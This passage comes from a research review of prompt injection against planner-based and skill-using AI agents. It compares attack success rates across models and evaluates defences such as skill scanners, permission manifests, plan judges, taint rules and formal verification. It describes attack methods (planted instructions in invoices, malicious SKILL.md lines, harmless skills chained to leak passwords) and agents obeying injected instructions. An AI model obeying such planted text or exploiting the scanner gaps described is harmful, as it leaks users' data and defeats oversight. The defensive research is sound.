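The paper's own results also count against the claim. In a separate analysis, Llama 3.1 8B examined each plan in four stages, including a check for violations in any single step. It found a single-step violation in all 14 cases, and in 13 of them it also found a violation that arose only from the combination of steps. Ahad and colleagues accept that every case was detectable at the level of single steps. They say the gap is between classifiers that react to wording and models that can reason about meaning. A better classifier might well close that gap.

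One classifier, WildGuard, flagged 16 of the 42 steps, although the abstract states that every step passed "six independent classifier families". WildGuard also flagged 7 of 24 steps from harmless plans, so its warnings did little to distinguish attacks from harmless plans. Another classifier, Prompt Guard, flagged 11 of the 14 attack plans and all eight harmless ones.

The same caution applies to the judge that found a suspicious step every time. A judge that flagged every step involving an outside service would also score 14 out of 14, but it would flag too many harmless steps to be useful in an office. When Llama 3.1 8B rated whole plans for policy violations, it wrongly flagged 36% of the versions that complied with policy. To show that step-level judging works, the researchers would have to run the judge on the steps of harmless plans and report how often it flags them. Without that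 figure, the paper doesn't establish whether better step-level checks would work.

A narrower version of the claim is sound. Suppose company policy allows extracting customer records for an internal audit and publishing product prices to Power BI, but forbids a plan that extracts customer records and publishes them there. Suppose also that the extraction step reads the same as in the audit, and the publishing step reads only "publish the table to Power BI", as it would for the prices. A checker that sees one step at a time, however capable, can't block the forbidden plan without also blocking one of the permitted ones. This depends on the publishing step leaving out where the table came from. If the step said that the table contained customer records, the checker would have enough information to flag the data protection agreement as an issue.

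## Are more capable planners more exposed?

The published experiments don't support a general rule that stronger planners are more exposed to attack. Larger models carried out more attacks than smaller ones in some experiments and fewer in others, and none of the experiments varied planning ability while keeping everything else about the model the same. Ahad and colleagues nevertheless recommend that anyone upgrading a planning model test it for harmful plans as well as for good work, because "stronger planning models directly expand the attack surface". If they are right, giving the invoice agent a better planner would make it more dangerous even with the same skills installed.

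### Reasons to expect either answer

If a malicious mailer's SKILL.md contains a line far down saying that finished reports also go to an archive address, a weak planner may overlook it. A strong one reads the whole file, works out that the copy can only go out after the formatter has run, and orders the steps accordingly. The same ability to connect distant steps can cause a leak even without an attacker, because a planner can build the chain that sends passwords to the support desk only if it sees that the settings reader's output can feed the formatter. A capable agent is also more likely to finish the task. If a weak one gets stuck before the email goes out, many studies record a failed attack.

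But a planner that can connect distant steps might also notice that a plan reads passwords in its first step and sends them outside the company in its third. Developers also train their models to resist injections, and their newest and most capable models usually get the latest version of that training. Being able to write a plan doesn't guarantee that a model will recognize the danger in it, though. When Ahad and colleagues had gpt-oss-20b assess 14 plans it had written, with no further context, it flagged none of them.

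Comparing two models seldom tests planning ability alone, because the models may also differ in design, training data and how much work their developers put into safety. An agent can also have a low attack success rate because it tries to obey the attacker and fails.

### Fourteen scenarios and two planners

Ahad and colleagues base their claim on a comparison of two models. With gpt-oss-20b as the planner, 10 of 14 scenarios (71%) led to a plan that broke company policy. With Llama 3.1 8B, 5 did (36%). But Llama produced a plan in only 9 scenarios, so 56% of its plans broke policy. More than half of the 36-point gap therefore comes from scenarios in which Llama produced no plan, and failing to plan is not a useful defense against this attack.

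Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a gap at least this large, in either direction, if both models were equally prone to break policy. That probability is about 0.13 for 10 of 14 against 5 of 14, and about 0.66 for 10 of 14 against 5 of 9. Researchers usually want a value below 0.05 before they treat a difference as real.

This test treats the two sets of results as unrelated, although both models received the same 14 requests. The paper doesn't list Llama's results by scenario, but it reports that all five violations fell into two of its four categories, those in which the plan sends data to an outside address or builds in a live link. gpt-oss-20b broke policy in all eight scenarios in those categories. So gpt-oss-20b alone broke policy in five scenarios, and Llama alone in none. A paired test on these counts gives a probability of about 0.06, which is more suggestive.

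The comparison still doesn't show that better planning made gpt-oss-20b break policy more often. If gpt-oss-20b broke policy on all five requests that Llama failed to plan, then both models broke policy on five of the nine that Llama did plan. At the other extreme, gpt-oss-20b could have broken policy on all nine, compared with Llama's five.

The set-up may also have made gpt-oss-20b more likely to produce violations. The model wrote the requests as well as the plans, and the researchers kept the wordings that scored best on criteria that included how easily they split into steps. Llama 3.1 8B was one of the judges, so it helped to judge its own plans. The two models also come from different developers, so they differ in much more than planning.

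### Attacking the planner and strengthening it

A cleaner comparison would change the planner and keep the executor the same. *PEAR* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this for a few pairs of models. Its planner can replan after seeing the executor's results. Its 84 user tasks cover banking, Slack messages, travel and office work.

In one set of experiments, researchers injected text in different places. The table shows how often each placement led to a harmful action.

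| Where the injected text went | GPT-5-mini planner, GPT-5-nano executor | Gemini 2.5 Flash in both roles |
|---|---|---|
| The planner's first input | 82.0% | 88.6% |
| The planner's instructions to the executor | 60.6% | 85.4% |
| The executor's report back to the planner | 76.1% | 77.9% |
| The planner's system prompt | 84.4% | 85.2% |
| The executor's system prompt | 70.9% | 85.2% |

For the GPT pair, attacks on the planner clearly worked better, probably because a corrupted plan affects every later subtask. For Gemini, the advantage was small and vanished with altered system prompts. The report row matters for replanning because that text arrives after the first plan exists, and attacks using it still succeeded more than three-quarters of the time.

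These results suggest where an attacker should aim, but they don't show whether a stronger planner would resist injection better, because Dong and colleagues ran injections on only one pair of models in each family. They compared planners of different strengths using a different attack, in which the user asks for something malicious. From that comparison, they conclude that utility and vulnerability rise together within a model family. The completion figures below come from a separate test that allowed more rounds of planning.

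| Planner | Executor | User tasks completed | Harmful requests carried out | Requests for private data met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-nano | 81.6% | 85.0% | 75.5% |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5-nano | 86.6% | 82.5% | 77.5% |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5-mini | 85.2% | 81.0% | 73.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.0% | 83.5% | 73.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.6% | 93.0% | 80.5% |
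| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.8% | 87.0% | 69.0% |

The GPT rows don't fit the claim, because the weakest planner had the highest rate of harmful actions, 85.0% compared with 82.5% and 81.0% for the other two. Even the largest gap is only eight runs in 200, so the safest reading is that planner strength made no difference.

When Gemini Pro replaced Gemini Flash as the planner and Flash remained the executor, the agent completed more of the user's tasks, carried out more harmful requests (by 9.5 points) and gave away more private data (by 7 points). This is the best evidence in the study that a stronger planner can be more exposed. But it comes from only one pair of models, which may differ in safety training, and refusing a user's harmful request is a different skill from ignoring malicious instructions in an invoice.

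Dong and colleagues also tried to exhaust the agent's resources, and larger Gemini models did worse. The attacks succeeded 73.0% of the time with Flash in both roles and 91.5% with Pro in both. However, an attack counted as successful if the agent ran out of time or retries, and the researchers think larger models time out more often because they reason at greater length. If so, the result reflects the models' speed more than how readily they obey injected instructions.

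### When weakness looks like safety

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 40 jobs in a computer terminal, with 56 kinds of attack hidden in files, settings and program output. The agent runs one command at a time and has no separate planner. A language model judged whether each injection had influenced the agent's actions or decisions, and a program separately checked for concrete traces, such as a stolen file or a changed password.

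| Model | User tasks passed, no attack | Attacks succeeded, by the judge | Attacks succeeded, by the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 10.0% | 29.9% | 16.2% |
| GPT-5-Nano | 21.2% | 8.4% | 5.6% |
| GPT-5 | 62.5% | 26.3% | 25.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.5% | 12.6% | 19.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 52.5% | 8.4% | 8.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 57.5% | 41.9% | 36.2% |

GPT-5's behavior fits the argument for greater exposure. It often treated planted instructions as a necessary part of the job and carried them out along with the user's task, which the judge counted as complete in 94.3% of its attacked runs. GPT-5-Nano was much less exposed, and its lower competence probably explains only part of the difference. Under attack, Nano passed the tests on 28.9% of user tasks and GPT-5 on 61.7%. Dividing the program's attack rate by these figures gives 19% for Nano and 42% for GPT-5, so a large gap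 remains. This adjustment is rough because a planted instruction may be easier to carry out than the user's task.

Comparing GPT-5 with GPT-5.4 suggests the opposite. The two passed the same share of user tasks, yet the newer model succumbed to fewer attacks on both measures. Llama 3.2 3B could do little of the users' work and still succumbed to many attacks, so low capability doesn't always protect a model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a judged rate of only 3.2%, but a cost limit cut its runs short, and Nguyen and colleagues warn against reading the result as robustness.

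Across 16 of the models, Nguyen and colleagues found a weak negative correlation (−0.28) between attack success and scores on MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge and reasoning exam. GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 were not among the 16. Success on the benchmark's own user tasks, which the results table lists for 18 models, is arguably a better measure of an agent's ability. Its correlation with attack success is 0.07, or practically none, when the judge scores both tasks and attacks, and 0.53 when programs check both.

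The difference makes sense if incompetence prevents agents from completing attacks more than from attempting them. An agent that tries to upload a key but mistypes the command has been influenced, yet it may leave nothing for the program to find. So an operator who replaces a weak model with a strong one might see more real damage even if the new model is no more likely to follow injected instructions. The 0.53 is fragile because it comes from 18 models in six families and drops to 0.44 without Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The judge also misses some compromises that people would count.

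Models that took more steps on ordinary tasks tended to have higher attack success rates (a correlation of about 0.50). But within a single model, longer runs were no more likely to end in a successful attack, so the number of steps alone is unlikely to be the cause.

Comparing models of different sizes within the same family is a better way to test the effect of size. In *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) made this comparison on choosing the document most relevant to a search, a task that involves no planning. One attack plants an instruction to choose a particular document, and a subtler one redefines what counts as relevant. In the table, each attack rate is for choosing between two documents, and ranking quality is scored from 0 to 1 on a full search without an attack.

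| Model | Ranking quality | Obeyed a direct order | Adopted the attacker's criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.23 | 15.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.67 | 61.2% | 38.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.72 | 95.5% | 91.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.72 | 99.1% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.55 | 99.9% | 75.3% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.62 | 99.6% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.72 | 95.7% | 8.0% |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.75 | 90.0% | 98.2% |
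| Qwen3 32B | 0.72 | 95.9% | 95.4% |
| Flan-T5-XL (3B) | 0.69 | 4.4% | 3.0% |

In the Gemma family, larger models were mostly easier to hijack. The smallest Gemma looks safe only because it can't do the task. A plain keyword search scored 0.51, and using that model to reorder the results made them worse. Qwen3 models of every size followed direct orders, but the subtler attack's success rate rose from 8% on the 8B model to 98% on the 14B. That increase would fit if larger models are more sensitive to subtle instructions, but the same attack also succeeded 75% of the time on the 0.6B model, which doesn't fit that explanation.

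Flan-T5-XL, an older design that reads the whole input in both directions before answering, ranked documents slightly better than Gemma 3 4B and almost never obeyed the attacker. A model can therefore rank documents well without being easy to hijack. None of these models had to plan, so the trend in Gemma is evidence about size and instruction following, and only indirect evidence about planners.

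### Family and training

In March 2026, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues) reported the largest test of current defences, a public competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. To succeed, an attack generally had to make the agent do something harmful and hide this from the user.

Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5%), followed by Sonnet 4.5 (1.0%) and Haiku 4.5 (1.3%), and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%). Across all the models, attack success had a weak negative correlation (−0.31) with scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and chance could easily explain it (*p* = 0.3). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both score around 85% on those questions, but attacks on Gemini succeeded nearly twice as often. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's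 family and training matter more than its capability.

The order within the Claude family doesn't clearly show that capability helps when the developer is the same, because Haiku ran with extended reasoning and Opus and Sonnet ran without it. The order also changes when the attack comes in a skill file. On SKILL-INJECT's obvious planted instructions, Haiku 4.5 did best of the three and Sonnet 4.5 did much the worst. Perhaps Haiku did well because it makes less use of skills, since it opened none in most runs when Song and Wei gave it a large library, but nobody has tested this explanation. Good results against hostile web pages and emails are therefore not enough to judge how well a multi-skill agent resists injected instructions.

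The competition also produced one comparison that comes close to varying reasoning alone. Dziemian and colleagues replayed successful attacks against two versions of Kimi K2. Of these attacks, 30% worked against the version that reasons before answering and 35% against the version that doesn't. Participants had developed some of the attacks against the reasoning version, which should have raised its rate. More reasoning therefore seems to have helped a little, provided the two versions don't differ in other ways. In the same replay, 16% of attacks worked against Gemini 3 Pro and 45% against its predecessor, but this comparison favours the newer model because nobody had tuned an attack to it.

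These agents had only one turn to act, so the competition barely tested long plans. CompoSkill addresses the question more directly, because its attacks succeed only if the agent connects several harmless skills. The attack success rates below are averages over five kinds of threat.

| Model | On Nanobot | On OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 15.2% | 12.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 25.4% | 36.6% |
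| LongCat-2.0 | 28.4% | 34.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 45.6% | 45.8% |

Liu and colleagues suggest that stronger frontier models are more cautious about assembling such chains. GPT-5.4 did well on the user tasks in *INFUSE*, so incompetence is unlikely to explain its low attack success rates. But the four models come from four developers, and the study did not separately measure how well each one plans. GPT-5.4's caution also depended on the type of harm. On Nanobot, attacks meant to waste resources succeeded 29.5% of the time against GPT-5.4, about as often as against DeepSeek-V4 (30.3%) and more often than against LongCat-2.0 (17.1%).

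Developers' own figures mostly show each flagship model resisting attacks better than the one before. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attacks on Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. In a more general test by the security company Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. Anthropic also reports an improvement from Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, and mentions new training methods. A jailbreak is an attempt to talk a model out of its safety rules, so that claim doesn't directly cover injections. In each case, capability and safety training improved together, so we can't tell from these figures how much each contributed.

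Results for the GPT-5.6 models, which were released together, point slightly the other way. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time on Sol, the flagship, 3.32% on Terra and 2.94% on Luna. The differences are less than a percentage point, so they are weak evidence that the flagship is more exposed, but they give no sign that it is safer. Direct attacks on Sol succeeded only about 0.05% of the time.

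Test conditions can matter more than the choice of model. According to VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. In a graphical interface, with extended reasoning on and no extra safeguards, attackers succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. For Opus 4.5, the success rate of strong attacks also rose with the number of attempts, from 4.7% after one to 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Opus 4.5's 0.5% attack success rate in the competition is lower partly because it counts every attempt, including participants' early failures.

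Even with no successful attacks in the 129 browser scenarios, the true rate for Opus 5 could be as high as 2.3%, assuming the scenarios were a random sample of the attacks it will meet. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) notes, in discussing alignment tests, that seeing no failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings. Comparing developers is harder still because they don't publish the same kinds of measurement, as VentureBeat found in a review of four of them.

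### An experiment that would isolate planning

A good test would start from one model that has already had its general and safety training. The researchers would train one copy further on ordinary planning problems, such as putting steps in order and recovering when one fails, with no attacks or refusals in the material. A second copy would get the same amount of training on something unrelated, such as translation. Half of each group would then also learn to resist injections, which gives four planners:

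| | No extra resistance training | Extra resistance training |
|---|---|---|
| Extra planning training | A | B |
| Unrelated training | C | D |

Comparing A with C measures the effect of planning, and comparing B with D shows whether that effect survives safety training. All four would use the same executor, tools, skills and harness. Because further training can weaken a model's safety behaviour, the researchers would have to check that all four still refuse plainly harmful requests equally often. Varying a single model's reasoning effort would take fewer resources, but reasoning may also help the model recognise attacks, so that version couldn't separate this ability from planning.

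The researchers would pair each attack with a control task in which the user asks for the same action, so that a planner's inability to perform the action isn't mistaken for resistance to the attack. For example, if a planted instruction tells the invoice agent to send a copy of the summary to a stranger's address, in the control task the user asks it to send a copy to a colleague. The main analysis would include only actions that all four planners complete reliably when a user asks. The researchers would also record separately whether each planner read the planted text, added the requested step to its plan, completed the step and warned the user.

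The test should cover instructions hidden in invoices, instructions in a malicious skill, and harmless skills that become dangerous together. A better planner could plausibly resist the instructions in invoices but combine harmless skills in dangerous ways more often, and an average over all three cases would hide that. Attackers should get the same number of attempts against each planner, since an attack tuned to one may not work on another.

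Fourteen scenarios would be far too few. If each planner gets a different set of scenarios, a study needs about 30 per planner to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 71% and 36%. It needs about 145 per planner to detect a difference between 71% and 56%, the rates among completed plans in Ahad and colleagues' study. Giving every planner the same scenarios and comparing their results on each one should reduce those numbers.

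If planner A wrote more harmful steps into its plans than C did, Ahad and colleagues would be right that planning ability itself increases exposure. If both wrote equally many and A just completed more of them when the researchers restored the harder actions, the danger would come from skill at carrying out plans. Limiting what the executor can do would then matter more than the choice of planner.

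## What can be checked before a plan runs?

An operator who doesn't know which planner resists attacks best can still inspect the skills and the plan before the agent makes its first tool call. For the invoice agent, the operator could check each skill package, then the set of installed skills, and finally the planner's steps. Checking a single package may uncover a script that steals passwords, but only checking the plan can reveal that today's failure report will send the settings file to the support desk.

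### Scanning one skill

A skill scanner inspects one skill package before anyone installs or uses it. The simplest scanners search the files for fixed patterns, such as a command that downloads a program and runs it. Others also use a language model, which can check whether an action suits the skill's purpose. For example, a skill that sends email needs network access, but one that formats reports probably doesn't.

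SKILLLITE, which Ou and colleagues published in September 2026, checks skills with both ordinary programs and a language model. The programs first search a skill's instructions, code and settings for sensitive actions, and decode some kinds of hidden content. The model, which is small enough to run on a company's own computer, reads SKILL.md and lists the capabilities that the stated job should need. It then reviews the programs' findings and decides whether the skill is malicious. Removing the step that works out the skill's purpose raised the share of malicious skills that SKILLLITE missed on one benchmark from 3.9% to 70.8%.

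The hardest of their three benchmarks contains the 157 malicious skills confirmed in the January marketplace survey, together with 299 harmless ones.

| Scanner | Malicious skills missed | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Cisco Skill Scanner, rules only | 92.8% | 4.4% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, with a language model | 18.5% | 26.4% |
| NVIDIA SkillSpector, rules only | 84.1% | 13.7% |
| NVIDIA SkillSpector, with a language model | 79.1% | 20.7% |
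| SkillWard | 92.9% | 0.3% |
| Skill Vetter | 10.8% | 23.8% |
| Tencent AI-Infra-Guard | 12.7% | 16.7% |
| SKILLLITE | 26.3% | 4.8% |

SKILLLITE has the best balance, but it missed a quarter of the real malicious skills. Ou and colleagues found that it mainly missed skills whose sensitive actions seemed to fit their declared purpose, much like the backup instruction in SKILL-INJECT. The researchers ran most of the rival scanners on the same small model as SKILLLITE, so those scanners might do better in ordinary use.

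Even with a false alarm rate of 4.8%, most warnings will be wrong when few skills are malicious. Suppose a marketplace has 10,000 skills and 0.16% of them are malicious, the confirmed share in the January survey. SKILLLITE would catch about 12 of the 16 malicious skills and flag about 480 harmless ones, so about one warning in 40 would be right. If 12% were malicious, as Koi found on ClawHub in early 2026, about two warnings in three would be right.

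Badhe and Tiwari found a similar trade-off when they tested checks on skills entering a repository. Fixed rules covering signatures, altered files and dangerous code admitted 52.9% of malicious skills and rejected no harmless ones. Adding a language model that compared each skill's instructions with its description and permissions cut the share of malicious skills admitted to 7.9%, but raised the share of harmless skills rejected to 20%.

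Treating every update as a new submission caught 92.5% of malicious updates but also rejected 37% of harmless ones. The check measured how much the new text differed from the old, and honest authors often rewrite their instructions.

### Three scanners against a chain of skills

A scanner that judges each skill correctly can still pass every skill in a harmful chain. In CompoSkill, Liu and colleagues used three scanners to screen an agent's skills on the Nanobot platform and removed every skill that a scanner flagged. They measured how often the agent still formed the complete risky chain and how well it did on ordinary tasks.

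| Scanner | Risky chains formed | Score on ordinary tasks (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 0.69 |
| OpenClaw SkillsGuard | 36.8% | 0.72 |
| Cisco Skill Scanner | 40.8% | 0.67 |
| NVIDIA SkillSpector | 31.6% | 0.60 |

The scanners prevented between a third and a half of the chains, although they never look at two skills together. They did so by removing individual skills, which breaks a chain when the agent needs one of them. Removing the same number of skills at random might have broken some chains too, but that wasn't tested. SkillSpector, the strictest of the three, lowered the score on ordinary tasks the most.

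The rates correspond to 48, 28, 31 and 24 runs out of 76, the number of tasks for one kind of threat. The first rate also equals the paper's main result for data theft with LongCat-2.0. The test therefore probably covered one threat and one model, which is too little to rank the scanners. It also counted chains formed rather than harm done, so it doesn't establish how many attacks the scanners would have stopped.

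### Permission manifests

A scanner has to infer what a skill can do, whereas a permission manifest lists what the skill may do, and a person or program can read it before installation. In *SkillGuard* (2026), each entry names a capability, such as creating a process, and specifies the entry's effect, a priority for settling conflicts between entries, and a message for the user. Optional constraints can narrow the permission, for example to files in the current workspace or to paths with a certain prefix.

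SkillGuard translates each tool call into one of its standard capabilities, so the same manifest can work on products whose tools have different names. The allowed-tools field in Claude Code, by contrast, doesn't restrict a skill.

A manifest for the invoice reader might allow it to read one folder and deny it network access. Before the run, a program could compare the plan with the manifests and reject it if the invoice reader would open the settings file. This check is only useful if something also enforces the manifest during the run. It also can't catch a harmful chain in which every skill stays within its permissions. For example, one skill may need to read settings and another to send messages, but neither manifest covers what happens to a password passed from the first to the second.

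### Cleaning up what the planner reads

Badhe and Tiwari's metadata validation layer checks and edits the descriptions and permissions that the planner receives when it chooses a skill. It removes known injection patterns, invented recommendations and marketing language. It also compares the description with what the skill's instructions do, and replaces the attacker's list of permissions with a verified one. It does not change the skill's workflow. The table gives the share of requests for which the planner chose the malicious skill.

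| What the attacker did | Without validation | With validation |
|---|---|---|
| Added a fake recommendation | 45.64% | 8.72% |
| Promised local processing while requesting network access | 27.27% | 0% |
| Concealed sensitive permissions | 11.36% | 5.68% |
| Wrote an ordinary description and hid the harm in the workflow | 9.88% | 2.47% |
| Put instructions to the planner in the description | 4.69% | 3.65% |

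Validation worked best against claims that a program can compare with other information. For example, the validation layer can compare a promise of local processing with a request for network access, which contradicts it. Validation helped least against direct instructions, but those seldom succeeded even without it. The two rates in the last row are consistent with 9 and 7 successes in 192 attempts, a difference that could easily be chance.

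The experiment's reported results don't include how often the planner still chose the best harmless skill. If the layer removes every claim that a skill is official, it also removes the true ones, and the company's own mailer loses an advantage it deserves. A publisher's signature could restore that information in a form an attacker can't simply type. Validation also doesn't address persuasive descriptions that are accurate, or planners that combine two honestly described skills in a harmful way.

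### Checking the installed set

Wang and colleagues propose a check that runs when a user adds a skill to an agent. It uses their eight capabilities and ten forbidden combinations. Let *U* be all the capabilities of the skills already installed, and *U′* the capabilities after adding the new one. The check looks for every forbidden combination *f* such that

*f* ⊆ *U′* and *f* ⊄ *U*,

meaning that the agent would have all the ingredients for *f* only after the installation. If any such combination is rated critical, the check blocks the skill. If there are only less severe ones, it warns the user. A second mode lists which installed skill supplies the missing ingredient, with the text or code that led the program to assign each capability.

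The number of possible skill combinations grows quickly. Twenty skills form 190 pairs, 1,140 groups of three and more than a million groups of two or more. The check avoids going through these groups by pooling the skills' capabilities and comparing the pool with ten patterns, which took under a millisecond for the paper's collection of 1,520 skills. Checking pairs of skills would also find every violation in this scheme. Some forbidden combinations have three capabilities, but each contains a forbidden combination of two, and no more than two skills are needed to supply two capabilities.

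That shortcut fails for harms that need three separate components, as when a third skill joins a list of names to a list of salaries. Wang and colleagues leave larger groups to future work.

A person can't review warnings as quickly as the program produces them. At the rates Wang and colleagues found, a user with twenty skills that each passed individually would get about 42 flagged pairs, of which perhaps eight deserve attention.

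The skills that the invoice agent needs for its job would also trigger a warning. Its invoice reader reads files and its mailer sends data over the network, and the scheme calls this combination data exfiltration. The user would presumably accept the warning. If the user later installs a skill that reads the customer database as files, the first mode raises no new warning for that combination, because *U* already contains it. The fast check is therefore least informative for agents that already have many capabilities, although their skills can be combined in the most ways. The user could still find the customer reader and the mailer paired in the list of pairs.

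### Judging the whole plan

Once the planner has written its steps, a checker only has to consider those steps, rather than everything the skills could do together. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, divides methods for verifying plans into model checking, static analysis, theorem proving and judgement by a language model. The first three need rules that a program can evaluate, while a language model can work from a policy written in ordinary prose.

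Ahad and colleagues combine a language-model judge with a few fixed rules. The judge, called the Compositional Intent Verifier, runs on the small model Mistral 7B. It reads all the steps of a plan together, and to reject the plan it must quote the policy clause that the plan breaks. This is meant to prevent vague suspicion from counting as a violation. For the Power BI plan, the judge can quote the rule on data protection agreements.

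The fixed rules use taint analysis, which marks data at its source and follows the mark to its destination. They flag plans that send data outside the company, retrieve more data than the task needs, deploy automatically without approval, or join fields that could identify a person. A plan that extracts customer records in its first step and sends them to an external service in its third triggers a rule, even though neither extracting the records nor publishing a table does so on its own.

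Together, the judge and the rules flagged all ten confirmed attacks and none of eight harmless plans. Catching all ten attacks does not show how well the checks detect attacks, because a plan counted as a confirmed attack only if the judge had called it unsafe.

The judge's verdicts on all 14 plans are more informative. A different model had rated every plan a policy violation. The Compositional Intent Verifier called ten unsafe and four uncertain, and it could not quote a clause for those four. It caught 71% of the violations if all four were real violations, but it was right not to call them unsafe if none was. The study doesn't show whether they were violations, because nobody who knew the policies labelled the plans independently.

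The taint rules are better evidence, since they played no part in the definition. They fired on nine of the ten confirmed attacks and on three of the four uncertain plans. The confirmed attack they missed put client data in a shareable link, and its wording didn't match the rules' keywords. But the four rules closely match the four mechanisms that the researchers used to design the attacks, so they would probably catch a smaller share of attacks that someone else designed.

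Eight harmless plans are also too few to establish a low false alarm rate. The judge flagged none of them, but its true rate could still be as high as 31%. It also cleared five policy-compliant versions of the attacks, which the other model had wrongly flagged. If all 13 cases are typical of harmless work, the true rate could be as high as about 21%.

The judge would often need a person's help. Ahad and colleagues propose automatically rejecting a plan when the judge gives a probability above 0.85 that it is unsafe, and sending borderline cases to a human reviewer. Only four of the ten attacks were rated above 0.85. The other six were rated from 0.12 to 0.79, so stopping them would depend on how low the threshold for review was and on what the reviewers decided, neither of which the study tested.

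### Proving something about values that nobody knows yet

A plan for the invoices can't contain the total, because the agent hasn't opened the files yet. A verifier can still prove that certain rules will hold whatever the total is. In *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), the planner writes its plan in a small programming language with branches and named values. Dafny, an automatic verifier, then checks the plan before the agent calls any tool.

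One of their examples is an airline agent that must cancel a reservation. Company policy allows this only if the passenger hasn't yet flown any part of the trip. As a formula, the rule is

∀*c* ∃*c′*: *c′* ≺ *c* ∧ *c′*.id = *c*.id ∧ *c′*.result = true,

where *c* is any call that cancels a reservation and *c′* is a call that checks that no flight has been flown. The check must come before the cancellation (*c′* ≺ *c*), concern the same reservation and return "true". A second rule allows cancellation only within 24 hours of booking. The planner writes a plan that looks up the booking and cancels it if it is less than a day old. Dafny rejects the plan because no path contains the flight check, and the planner gets a description of the fault so that it can try again.

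The verifier doesn't know how old the booking is. It treats the age as a symbol that could stand for any permitted number, and examines both branches. It also proves that the agent can't get stuck between them. If Σ is everything known at some point in the plan, and *g₁* to *gₙ* are the conditions on the branches that leave it, then the verifier must prove

Σ ⟹ (*g₁* ∨ … ∨ *gₙ*).

Suppose the invoice plan sends the summary if the total is below £5,000 and, if the total is above £5,000, asks the user. The proof fails because a total of exactly £5,000 fits neither branch.

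Soteria's rules can also require a value to come from a particular source. For example, a refund amount must come from a lookup of the reservation, so the agent can't make one up. A similar rule for the invoice agent could require the total to come from the extraction step. This would stop the planner from estimating totals when it avoids the invoice reader. It would not catch a false amount that a supplier put in the invoice, because that amount would also come from the extraction step.

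In tests on 207 tasks with four models, Soteria had 100% conformance to the rules, while the best of the other systems reached 93%. Soteria also has a monitor that blocks any call that would break the same rules during the run, so this result doesn't show that the plans were good. The advance check more plausibly contributed to task success, because a plan that already satisfies the rules gives the agent a route to follow when the monitor blocks something else. Task success was 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points higher than the best alternative for each combination of model and benchmark.

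The proofs depend on people getting the rules right. In Soteria, a language model drafts the rules from the policy document, and a person then checks them against the policy clause by clause, correcting errors and adding missing rules. The rules can only cover the sequence of tool calls, so there is no obvious way to express a ban on sending a misleading summary. If the planner can't produce a fully verified plan within a set number of attempts, Soteria continues with the best partly verified one.

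He and colleagues reduce the work by verifying each standard procedure once. The planner can then use it as a single step with known requirements and results. A skill suits this approach in some ways, since it also packages a procedure for reuse. But SKILL.md contains free prose, which someone would have to turn into a formal procedure before a verifier could check it.

### What a person can approve

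The user can also read the plan and decide whether to let the agent begin. For the invoice task, the table separates what the user can check at that point from what depends on the run.

| Step | Visible in the plan | Not yet known |
|---|---|---|
| Open this week's invoices | The folder and the dates | What the files contain |
| Extract and add up the amounts | Which script does it | Whether every file opens, and the total |
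| Format the summary | Which skill does it | The text of the summary |
| Email the summary | The accountant's address | The text of the email |

A reviewer has a good chance of noticing a fifth step that copies the summary to an unfamiliar archive. The added step is harder to spot when it looks like a precaution, as with the malicious skill that offers to check recipients. Every step in the Power BI plan is visible, but only someone who knows the rule about data protection agreements would object. The clause that a plan-level judge quotes would help, because the reviewer could look up the rule and see whether it applies.

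A leak is also easier to spot when the plan states what data each step uses. "Email the report, which includes the contents of the settings file, to the support desk" reveals a possible leak that "Email the report to the support desk" would hide. A program that traces data through the plan could add such descriptions automatically, so that the reviewer doesn't have to work out what each step inherits from earlier steps.

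Some plans don't even specify the destination. If the last step is to reply to whoever sent the latest invoice, the user approves only a rule for choosing the recipient, and someone can become the recipient by sending an invoice. The user could approve the plan on condition that the address is already in the company's contacts. If the total isn't known yet, the user can't approve it, but can require the agent to stop if it exceeds £10,000 or if a file fails to open. A person or program has to check these conditions while the plan runs.

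A plan that uses skills may not show what the agent will do as clearly as an ordinary list of tool calls. If the agent plans from short descriptions and opens each SKILL.md only when it reaches that step, a user who approves "use the mailer" can't tell from the plan whether the mailer saves a draft or sends the email immediately. To show this, the plan would have to include the instructions the agent will follow, or at least the actions they require. It should also identify the exact version of each skill, since an author could change the file between approval and use. If a skill fetches its instructions from a web page, the plan can't identify a fixed version unless the agent saves a copy of the page for the reviewer to read.

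## What can contain the harm while a plan runs?

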